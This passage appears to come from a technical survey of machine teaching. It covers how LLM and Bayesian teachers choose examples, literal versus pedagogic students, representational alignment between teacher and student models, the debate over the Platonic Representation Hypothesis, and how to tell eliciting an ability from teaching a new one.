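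Starting points matter more for neural networks than for Devidze and colleagues' student. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang and colleagues compressed 60,000 images of handwritten digits into ten synthetic images, one per digit. A network trained on those ten images was nearly as accurate as one trained normally, but only if it started with the specific weights the images were designed for.

### Inferring a misconception from the student's answers

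A teacher can also learn about a student while teaching it. Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, tested whether a language model can do this. In each round, the teacher presents a problem, the student guesses, and the teacher reveals the correct answer. The student begins with a misconception that the teacher has to infer from the guesses.

One task is about fractions. Some students can add fractions but use the same method to multiply them, so they think 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5. Others can multiply fractions but add the numerators and denominators separately, so they think 1/2 + 1/4 is 2/6. The first group needs multiplication problems, especially ones with equal denominators, and the second needs addition problems. The other tasks are about English past tenses and an unknown numerical function.

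Ross and Andreas compared GPT-4 with ATOM, a purpose-built program. ATOM finds the type of student that best explains the guesses so far, then chooses the example that would most increase the probability that such a student assigns to the correct rule. With simulated students, ATOM did almost as well as a teacher given the student's type. GPT-4 did better than random selection but worse than both ATOM and a program that picked a student type at random and kept it throughout.

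At the end of the lessons, Ross and Andreas asked GPT-4 which type of student it had taught. It was right every time for past tenses, 67% of the time for fractions and 53% for functions. The function task had only two types of student, so 53% is barely better than chance, down from 64% after ten examples. Ross and Andreas think GPT-4 gave too much weight to recent answers. By the end the student had learned the function, and its correct answers no longer showed what it had originally misunderstood.

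People, however, learned about equally well from ATOM and GPT-4, and better from either than from random examples, although ATOM identified the student's type 71% of the time and GPT-4 53%. GPT-4 tended to start with small numbers, which may make a function easier for people to work out, while ATOM chose examples only by how many wrong rules they eliminated. GPT-4 seems to have made up for identifying individual students less accurately by using more information about what people find easy. It also helped that Ross and Andreas corrected any wrong answers in GPT-4's examples.

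Newer models do better on at least one test of this kind. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave models a map of one-way connections between stops worth different numbers of points. Acting as the teacher, the model saw the route a student took, knew it was the best route the student could find with the connections the student knew, and could reveal one more connection. A crude strategy is to reveal the connection between the most valuable stops, but this is useless if the student already knows it. A better strategy is to work out from the route which connections the student is missing. Most models scored close to the best possible teacher, and the second strategy explained their choices better than the first.

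Harootonian and colleagues also asked the teacher models to mark three connections the student probably didn't know before choosing one to teach. The same exercise had improved people's teaching, even after it ended. The models marked sensible connections but didn't reliably teach better afterwards, and some got worse. A model's ability to identify what a student doesn't know is therefore poor evidence of how well it will teach.

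Training can make a teacher model better at adapting to its student. In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model to tutor a 1.7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems, rewarding it according to how much the student improved. Most of the students needed a particular kind of help, such as a worked step or a comparison of two approaches, and the teacher wasn't told which. The students' average accuracy was 36% without help, 49% with the untrained teacher and 69% with the trained one. For three types of student that weren't used in training, accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

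The students' needs were partly artificial, because a filter blocked any help of the wrong kind and replied with a prepared hint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan. Understanding such a hint is much easier than diagnosing a misconception from wrong answers. But students with no special needs also scored higher with a teacher trained on varied students (76%) than with one trained only on students like them (63%), so the teacher trained on varied students had learned more than how to get past the filter.

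Other results suggest caution about tutoring scores and about the use of examples. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested five open-weight tutors in more than 5,000 conversations with simulated students and found that the choice of scoring criterion affected measured success more than any change to the models. In *TeachBench* (2026), giving teacher models example problems as well as a syllabus often produced smaller gains than giving them the syllabus alone. The teachers tended to drift into correcting the student's mistakes on those problems, neglecting the general ideas behind them.

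### What a student can infer from being taught

A student can also draw conclusions from what a helpful teacher left out, as in the last section's factory case. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations. Let h be a concept, d the example or examples shown, and P(h) the student's initial probability for h.

Teacher: P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_student(h | d)^α

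Student: P_student(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The teacher favors examples that lead the student to give the correct concept a high probability, and α controls how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among true examples, and as α grows it comes closer to always picking the best. The student uses Bayes' rule, based on how likely a teacher of each concept would have been to show this example. Each equation depends on the other, so Shafto and colleagues start with a student that assumes the examples are random, then apply the equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

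Suppose there are two equally likely concepts, {a} and {a, b}, and the teacher can show one member of the correct concept. The student sees a. A literal student assumes that the teacher picked at random. A teacher of {a} would always show a, and a teacher of {a, b} would show it half the time, so the student gives {a} a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

A helpful teacher of {a, b} would usually show b, because the literal student would then give {a, b} a probability of 1, compared with only 0.33 after seeing a. With α = 1, the teacher picks in proportion to those numbers, so it shows a with probability 0.33 / (0.33 + 1), or one quarter. A student that expects this gives {a} a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.80, after seeing a. Further rounds of this reasoning raise that probability.

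| Rounds of reasoning | Chance that a teacher of {a, b} shows a | Student's probability for {a} after seeing a |
|---|---|---|
| None (literal student) | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| One | 1/4 | 0.80 |
| Two | 1/6 | 0.86 |
| Three | 1/8 | 0.89 |

As the rounds continue, the student's probability that b isn't in the concept approaches 1, because a helpful teacher would have shown b if it were. With α = 2, the probability reaches 0.91 after a single round.

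The inference also depends on what the teacher could have shown. If the teacher can say "b is not in the concept", then b is the best example for either concept, because its label identifies the correct one. Both concepts then stay at 0.50 after the student sees example a, however many rounds it reasons through. A student that doesn't realise the teacher had this option would wrongly favour {a}. Shafto and colleagues note that the equations generally have several solutions and that the starting assumption selects one. The teacher and student therefore need to agree on the available examples and the starting assumption, as well as on the teacher being helpful.

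Shafto and colleagues tested the theory on 73 students at the University of Louisville, in a game where one person marks points to show another where a rectangle is. The theory predicts that a teacher who marks two points inside the rectangle will put them in opposite corners, and that the learner will draw the smallest rectangle around them. Participants acting as teachers placed points nearly seven times as densely in the corners as elsewhere in the rectangle. Participants who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners. Those who chose the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, showed no such tendency.

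*Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people use examples to teach regular expressions, which are patterns that some strings of text match and others don't. People's examples came in related clusters and looked quite unlike random samples. As a proof of concept, the study used this behaviour to add reasoning about teaching to an existing learning algorithm.

### Showing versus doing

A demonstration can help in the same way. People who want to teach a task often perform it differently from people who just want to get it done. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues give the example of a cook who makes sure a beginner sees her wash her hands after touching raw chicken.

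Their model applies Shafto and colleagues' idea to sequences of actions. Someone doing a task mostly takes the actions that bring the most reward, and an observer infers the likely goal from those actions. Someone showing the task chooses the path that makes the observer most likely to infer the right goal. If the goal is in the upper right and another possible goal is in the lower right, it is better to go up first, because going right first would fit either goal.

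In an experiment with a grid like this, people took such revealing paths to two of the goals in an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials when asked to show the goal to a partner, and in 1.1 out of 3 when asked only to reach it. In another experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or made people lose points when they stepped on it. People showing which colours were safe took detours across several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops on them. They returned to a tile 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for people just doing the task. They earned about as many points, because they didn't lose any by stepping on safe tiles.

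Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour. The algorithm assumed that everyone was just doing the task, but it still learned the rewards better from the people who were demonstrating it. A student can therefore benefit from good teaching even if it treats the teacher's examples as ordinary behaviour. This matters for fine-tuning because a language model trained with the usual loss is a literal student, meaning that its training takes no account of why an example is in the dataset.

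### The cost of wrongly assuming a teacher

A student that wrongly assumes it is being taught will draw conclusions that are too strong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from a person's behaviour whether it may also walk on the grass. The person walks on the pavement. If she was trying to teach the robot, she would have walked on the grass if it was allowed, so the robot can conclude that grass is forbidden. If she was just going somewhere, she might have taken the pavement even if grass was allowed. This is the {a} and {a, b} case again, with pavement as a and grass as b.

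The table gives the student's average loss in that case, where loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct concept. The pedagogic student assumes that the examples were chosen to be helpful and does one round of reasoning.

| How the example was chosen | Literal student | Pedagogic student |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the concept | 0.477 | 0.514 |
| By a helpful teacher | 0.340 | 0.313 |

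Milli and Dragan prove that in any task where teacher and student share the same goal, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst with ties possible: a helpful teacher with a pedagogic student, a helpful teacher with a literal student, random examples with a literal student, and random examples with a pedagogic student. The proof compares each combination with the next. With a helpful teacher, the pedagogic student does at least as well as the literal one because its method is the best response to such a teacher. A literal student does at least as well with a helpful teacher as with random examples because the teacher chose its examples to suit a literal student. With random examples, the literal student does at least as well as the pedagogic one because it correctly assumes that nobody is teaching.

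They conclude that the literal assumption is safer. The theorem shows that the literal student's worst result is no worse than the pedagogic student's. But it compares a literal student that has a helpful teacher with a pedagogic student that doesn't, and much of the difference comes from the better examples. A student usually can't choose its teacher, so it also needs to know how each assumption affects its loss when the examples are the same. In the table, assuming a helpful teacher reduces the loss by 0.027 if there is one and increases it by 0.037 if there isn't. The student should make that assumption only if it is at least 57% sure that its teacher is helpful. The theorem doesn't determine these amounts, and the threshold could be different in other tasks.

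The evidence from real people favours the literal student more strongly. Milli and Dragan took the paths from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles and had simulated robots infer from them which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. As expected, the pedagogic robot did badly with people who were just doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers that followed the theory exactly.

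Real people evidently don't teach quite as the theory predicts. The teaching model described people better than the literal model did for only 70% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. People must also depart from the theory in other ways that reduce the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

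A more accurate model of the teacher doesn't necessarily help the robot infer the teacher's objective. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. It predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They prove that a model can predict demonstrations better and still lead to worse conclusions about what they mean. Some demonstrations are possible under only one objective, so the robot will interpret them correctly however badly it predicts how often they occur. Better predictions of these demonstrations raise the model's overall score without improving any inference. The robot's inferences improve only when the model handles ambiguous demonstrations better.

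Milli and Dragan instead suggest helping the teacher understand the student. A simple, literal student may be easier to understand, which would let the teacher choose better examples.

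## How far teacher and student must represent the world alike

A teacher that has exact information about how its student learns can still mislead it if the two differ in which items they treat as similar. A representation is a model's internal description of an input. In a neural network, it is usually a long list of numbers called a vector, and the network treats two inputs as similar when their vectors are close. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems match in which things they treat as similar and which they treat as different.

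Suppose six items lie on a line in the order 1 to 6. Items 1 to 3 belong to category A and items 4 to 6 to category B. The teacher reveals the labels of items 2 and 5, the middle item of each category, and the student gives every other item the label of the nearest revealed one. A student with the items in the same order labels the other four correctly. But suppose the student swaps items 2 and 5, so its order is 1, 5, 3, 4, 2, 6. Items 1 and 3 are now next to item 5, so the student labels them B. Items 4 and 6 are next to item 2, so it labels them A. All four labels are wrong, although both of the teacher's labels were correct.

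A teacher that knows less can do better if it orders the items the same way as its student. Suppose it wrongly takes item 3 for a B. The middle of its category A is now between items 1 and 2, and the middle of its category B is between items 4 and 5, so it might reveal either 1 or 2, and either 4 or 5. If it reveals 2 and 5, the student still gets all four remaining items right. With any other choice, the student may get item 3 wrong but gets the other three right.

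### Measuring alignment

One way to measure alignment is to list the distances between every pair of items in each system and correlate the two lists. Neuroscientists developed this method and call it representational similarity analysis. With six items, each list has 15 distances. For the student with items 2 and 5 swapped, the correlation with the teacher is 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement.

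Another measure is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that the two systems have in common, averaged over all items. The table uses k = 2, for which two unrelated orderings of six items would score 0.40 on average.

| Student's order | Correlation of distances | Overlap of neighbours | Correct out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 6 5 4 3 2 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
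| 1 2 4 3 5 6 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 2 1 4 5 6 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 6 2 3 4 5 1 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 5 3 4 2 6 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0 |

Reversing the whole line makes no difference, because alignment depends on how items relate to each other, not on where they are. Swapping 3 and 4 moves each item only one place, so the correlation stays high, but both items cross the boundary between the categories and the student gets both wrong. Swapping 1 and 3 moves the items further and lowers the correlation more, but both stay in category A, so the swap does no harm. Teaching depends on which items are out of place, and a single alignment score doesn't record that.

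### The grid study

In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) separately varied a teacher's accuracy and its alignment with the student. The items sat on a square grid, and an item's position was its representation. The teacher revealed one labelled item per category, and the student labelled the rest. The researchers misaligned teacher and student by randomly swapping items on the teacher's grid, and they calculated alignment from how far the swapped items moved. They made the teacher less accurate by giving it wrong labels for some items.

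They describe the setting with a map T that takes each item from its place in the teacher's representation to its place in the student's. The true labelling is f, and the teacher's possibly mistaken version is f′. The teacher reveals items x₁ to xₙ with labels l₁ to lₙ, and the student receives

L = (T(xᵢ), lᵢ), for i = 1 to n

The student infers a labelling g for everything else from L, and the researchers measure how far g is from the true labels in the student's own space. A teacher can therefore fail in two separate ways, through a fault in T or a fault in f′. In the six-item case, the swap of items 2 and 5 is a fault in T, and the belief that item 3 is a B is a fault in f′.

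The simulated students copied the label of the nearest example, and the simulated teachers revealed an item at the centre of each category as they understood it. The categories were either the four quadrants or the six columns of a six-by-six grid. Sucholutsky and colleagues tried error rates from 0 to 90% with every degree of scrambling. Unless the error rate was very high, better-aligned teachers produced more accurate students than worse-aligned teachers with the same error rate. Some aligned teachers that made many errors did better than accurate but badly aligned teachers.

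The simulated teachers then taught 480 people. Some participants saw a blank six-by-six grid, and others saw a seven-by-seven grid of stick-figure dinosaurs whose features, such as neck length, varied with position. The 24 conditions, with 20 people in each, covered six levels of alignment. People generally did better with better-aligned teachers. Participants were about as accurate with a teacher that made no errors and had an alignment of 0.3 as with one that had an error rate of 40% and an alignment of 0.8.

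That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody in the experiment saw a wrong label. Testing every combination of error and alignment on people would have been too expensive, so the researchers added the errors afterwards by changing some of the true labels at random and marking the same answers again. If 40% of the labels change, a right answer has a 60% chance of staying right, and a wrong answer occasionally becomes right by luck. The result therefore mostly shows that people with the poorly aligned teacher scored a little over 60% of what people with the well-aligned teacher scored. When a teacher gives only one example per category, a real wrong label could mislead the student about the whole category. The simulated students did learn from wrong labels, so they are better evidence that alignment can make up for errors, but only for students that copy the nearest example.

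Alignment also predicted people's results less clearly when the categories were columns. On the blank grid, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59 across the six levels, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people don't expect categories to be columns. Several participants filled the grid with tiling patterns instead of extending each label to the cells around it.

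Teaching a class is harder, because one set of examples has to suit students with different grids. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated a teacher that knew every student's grid, tried 100 random sets of examples and kept the one with the best average result. With one student, this is as good as full alignment. As the class grew, average accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off.

They also tried assigning 1,000 simulated students to 30 teachers. Their method uses the simulations to estimate how well each student would do with each teacher, given the pair's alignment and the teacher's error rate. It then assigns each student the teacher with the highest estimate. The table shows the results when students and teachers varied independently. The pass mark was 45%, and guessing would score about 17%.

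| Assignment | Average accuracy | Accuracy of top tenth | Students passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 52% | 9% |
| Everyone to the most accurate teacher | 39% | 57% | 20% |
| By alignment and error rate | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| Best possible | 49% | 71% | 54% |

Taking alignment into account helped the strongest students but didn't raise the average. When the students came in clusters with similar grids, it did raise the average, but only from 37% to 38%. The best possible assignment reached 43%, so the method gained one point of a possible six. One likely reason for the small gain is that two students with the same alignment score can learn very different amounts from the same examples, as in the six-item table.

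Sucholutsky and colleagues list several limits of their simulations. The students only copy the nearest example, their representations never change, they get a single lesson, and they cannot tell how reliable the teacher is. The fixed representations matter most for neural networks, which revise theirs as they train.

### Whether separately trained models grow alike

The grid study sets alignment by hand, but real models get their representations from training. If separately trained models ended up with similar representations, a teacher could choose examples by its own measure of similarity, and those examples should suit most students. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

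Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could solve more tasks were more aligned with each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and caption, they checked whether the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model matched the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

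"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one photograph and exactly one description. A model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Up to a constant, the similarity it should give to observations a and b is

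similarity(a, b) = ln [ P(a near b) / P(a) ]

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall and P(a near b) is how often it occurs among the observations close to b. If umbrellas make up 1% of all observations but 4% of those near rain, the similarity of umbrellas and rain is ln 4, or 1.39. These frequencies are the same for photographs as for descriptions, because each photograph has one matching description. A model trained on either will therefore end up with the same table of similarities.

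The proof assumes that observations lose no information, but real observations lose some. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a photograph. They suggest that the amount of shared information limits alignment, and they found that more detailed captions increased it. The overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

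### Translating between models

Two models can relate inputs to each other in the same way but use completely different coordinates, as with the student whose line runs from 6 to 1. We should then be able to translate one model's vectors into the other's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages of text.

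Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two models' vectors without needing any text encoded by both. It trains on a million vectors from each model, made from different texts. The translated vectors should be indistinguishable from the other model's real ones, translating there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the relations between vectors.

To test the method, Jha and colleagues translated a text's vector from one model to another and looked for the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the second model. For texts like those in training, the nearest vector was the right one 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. For medical records the range was 1% to 100%, and the perfect scores came from two models built on the same base network. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, the range was 0% to 72%.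 They claim universality only for models with the same objective and the same kind of input, and their results support that claim much more for texts like those in training than for unfamiliar ones.

In principle, a teacher could use such a translation to approximate how the student represents its examples. But learning the translation takes a lot of data. For one pair of models, the translation found the right vector 92% of the time after training on a million vectors from the first model, 81% after 50,000 and 1% after 10,000.

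### Natural latents

These experiments show that certain models have similar representations, but they don't guarantee that other models will. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which one agent can be sure that another's representation contains a particular concept. Their agents, Alice and Bob, explain what they observe with latents, which are quantities they infer but don't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas.

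The argument considers two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and makes two assumptions about them, which Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on observables and mediation. Agreement on observables means that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Mediation means that each agent's latent explains the whole connection between the two parts, so that once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. For example, two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium are related only because they have the same temperature.

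They then require Alice's latent to satisfy redundancy, which means that it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. For example, either portion of the gas is enough to estimate its temperature. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, exactly when hers is natural. If hers is natural, X₁ and X₂ each reveal it, so they share that information. Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it must contain everything they share, including Alice's latent. The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. The same argument applies to X₂, so each variable alone must determine Alice's latent,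 which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. You can usually tell from either batch which side came up more often in the other. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority result, compared with one bit for a single toss of a fair coin.

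If the concept to be taught is a natural latent and the student meets the two assumptions, the student's representation already contains the concept and the teacher only has to point it out. But natural latents don't always exist. Even when they do, the two can disagree about other things, such as what the concept is called, and Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

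For teaching by a few examples, the more serious limit is that one representation can be a function of another without being aligned with it. When items 2 and 5 are swapped, each item's place on the student's line still determines its place on the teacher's, so the student has all the information it needs, yet it gets every answer wrong. The theorem covers what the student could work out from its representation, but not what it will infer from two examples.

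### How much of the similarity is real

Many objections to the Platonic hypothesis are about how to measure similarity. Besides the overlap of neighbours, researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two complete tables of similarities, much as the correlation of distances does.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA can be high even for unrelated networks. When vectors have many dimensions, random ones are nearly all at right angles to each other, so each input resembles only itself. Two unrelated networks then have almost the same table of similarities between inputs. Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck.

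Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling which caption belongs to which image, recalculating the score many times, and counting only the part of the real score that is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. The correction lowered the correlation between language models' capability and their CKA scores against vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but they find little evidence that the overall layout is converging.

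In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether shared nearest neighbours show that two models represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 image–caption pairs, so an input's ten nearest neighbours might not be very similar to it. The overlap in the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap between two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew. In a large collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car might show other cars in the same pose, while the nearest neighbours of its caption might describe the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the items within them differently.

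*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference is between relations and distances, rather than between neighbours and the overall layout. The paper compares each model's spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. More capable models had more links in common, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. The trend weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths, and the same happened with neighbours.

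In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to measures that test different things. The fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from testing agreement at a much finer scale, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, but ten out of 15 million are the nearest one in 1.5 million. About 88% of the shared links in the spanning trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours. Shi and colleagues also find that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend in CKA because it applies to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected scores still trended in the same direction. It therefore remains open whether the overall layout is converging.

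Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 after training, so models of similar design are evidently alike by this measure before they have learned anything. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether the hypothesis is true until its supporters specify which differences between two representations don't count.

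How closely the teacher's and student's representations must match depends on the lesson. With one example per category, most items are quite far from the example the student compares them with, so broad structure matters more than close neighbours. A teacher that works from text could probably teach a student that works from images to tell cars from boats. It might fail to teach the difference between two models of car, because the student could extend a label to other cars in the same pose rather than to cars of the same model.

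### Whether teaching needs alignment

The argument that alignment is necessary depends on three premises: the teacher chooses examples based on which items it represents as similar, the student extends each example to the items it represents as similar itself, and there are too few examples to correct the resulting mistakes. All three held in the grid study's simulations with a single student, but none has to hold in general.

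A teacher can choose examples by the student's similarities instead of its own, as the grid study's teachers did for their classes. To do this, it must know the student's representation but doesn't have to share it. If the teacher knows that a student has items 3 and 4 swapped, it can reveal those two as well as 2 and 5, and the student will get the rest right. A teacher that knows nothing about the student's representation can still quiz the student to find where it goes wrong, as Dasgupta and colleagues' procedure does.

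More examples can also make up for misalignment. For the student with items 2 and 5 swapped, the categories alternate along the line: A, B, A, B, A, B. Any unlabelled item next to a labelled one will get the wrong label, so the teacher has to reveal all six labels, where an aligned student would need only two. Four extra examples are trivial, but in a large problem labelling every item is usually impractical.

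Finally, a neural network can learn to separate inputs that it used to treat as alike, whereas the line and grid students can't rearrange their items. It may also match the teacher's answers without matching the teacher's representation. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which systems continued to agree in function although their internal representations were misaligned.

Alignment is therefore necessary only when a teacher relies on its own similarities to choose a few examples for a student that can't revise its own. Even then, it doesn't have to be perfect. The student with items 1 and 3 swapped learned everything, and Devidze and colleagues' theorem on mistaken feature maps also allows for small differences.

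### Whether alignment is enough

Even when teacher and student are perfectly aligned and every label is correct, the student can still fail by generalising with a different rule. People who filled the grid with tiling patterns weren't going to find the columns, however well the teacher's grid matched theirs. Language models can differ in a similar way. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that the models' representations agree mainly in the early processing of the input, and that this agreement doesn't extend to the computations that turn the input into an answer. The agreement is strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails.

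The similarities between teacher and student must also suit the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, tested this with robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers fine-tune these models on expert demonstrations. Some also train the model's internal features to resemble those of a separate vision model, hoping to improve how it represents space or objects. The vision model teaches through its representations rather than through examples, so the study directly tests whether aligning representations in itself helps.

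Zhang and colleagues tried 14 teachers on 16 tasks, using a robot model called π0.5 as the student. Eleven of the teachers were ready-made vision models, and none of them raised the success rate in familiar surroundings by more than one point. When the researchers changed the lighting and textures and added distracting objects, all eleven lowered it, by 10 to 39 points. With one teacher designed for 3D vision, the aligned robot was 5 points ahead early in training in familiar surroundings, but the lead disappeared, and by the end it was 13 points behind in the altered ones. Most of its failures came from mispositioning the gripper, although the 3D teacher was meant to improve precision.

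The teachers represented images as similar even when they called for different movements. Two images of a block look almost identical if the block has moved only a few centimetres, but the robot has to move differently to pick it up. Changing the table's colour alters the image a great deal but doesn't affect the movement. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored each teacher on whether the situations it represented as similar were followed by similar expert movements. In the altered surroundings, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with the student's success, whereas two standard measures of a vision model's quality predicted it poorly.

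All eleven vision models scored lower than π0.5, so aligning π0.5 with them replaced useful similarities with less useful ones. The only teacher that improved π0.5 was a copy of it trained on demonstrations from the altered surroundings, which the student never saw. DINOv2, one of the vision models that harmed π0.5, improved a different robot model that had scored lower than DINOv2.

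## Whether the student gains new knowledge or shows what it already had

A teacher can raise a student's score by bringing out an ability the student already had (elicitation), without the student gaining a new one (acquisition). In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, for example, the student's representation already contains the concept, and the teacher only has to point it out.

Examples that only bring out an existing ability won't help a student that lacks it. They are also easy to replace, because a different prompt or another teacher might bring out the same ability. If the student instead learns the ability from the examples, its gains depend on the teacher's knowledge.

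### Telling the two apart

A higher test score fits either explanation. It is more informative to let the student try each problem many times before any teaching. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A student that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If fine-tuning then raises its success rate to 60%, the student could already find the solution and has learned to find it reliably. If its initial success rate were instead one in ten million, it would have only a 0.01% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a jump to 60% would be hard to explain unless the student had learned something new.

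This test is easy to misread. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a student that guesses at random has a 63% chance of giving the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. Someone therefore has to check the student's working as well as its answer. Repeated failure doesn't prove that the student lacked the knowledge, because a better prompt might have produced the answer.

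A second approach is to vary the demonstrations or the student. If demonstrations without the relevant content raise the score just as much, that content didn't cause the gain. If the same demonstrations help one student a great deal and another hardly at all, the students' earlier training probably made the difference. The amount of data needed also helps distinguish the two cases. Gains from elicitation should level off after a few examples, while a student learning unrelated facts needs an example of each.

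Some cases have no clear answer. A student that can add and multiply single digits has all the parts of long multiplication, but it may never have put them together. Whether a demonstration elicits or creates that ability is partly a matter of definition, but experiments can measure how much other help the student would have needed without it.

### A digit the student had never seen

The clearest early case of a student gaining new knowledge is the experiment in which Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student had no earlier training, so it had no knowledge of 3s for the teacher to bring out. It made 206 errors on the test, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of 3s, so it recognised 87% of the 3s even before the researchers adjusted its tendency to answer "3".

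Hinton and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the student saw only 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of test images covering all ten digits, but this fell to 13.2% when they lowered its tendency to answer "7" and "8". The corrected figures slightly overstate the student's accuracy, because the researchers chose the corrections that worked best on the test images.

Hard labels could not have produced this result, since a student that sees only the labels "7" and "8" gets no information about the other digits. With soft labels, the teacher assigns some 7s a higher probability of being a 9 than it assigns other 7s, and the student can learn which strokes make a 7 look more like a 9. Students that learn from a language model's written answers usually don't get these probabilities, so the experiment shows that a student can gain new knowledge, but not how common this is.

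### Lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had developed and people had not. They then tested whether examples could teach these ideas, first to a weaker version of AlphaZero and then to four of the world's best players.

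Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because the ideas behind such moves probably emerged late in training. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, which leaves a record of the line of play it chose and the lines it rejected. Its network represents every position in those lines as a vector. The researchers treated a concept as another vector, v, and scored each position by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. They looked for a v that gave positions in the chosen line higher scores than those in the rejected line at every step.

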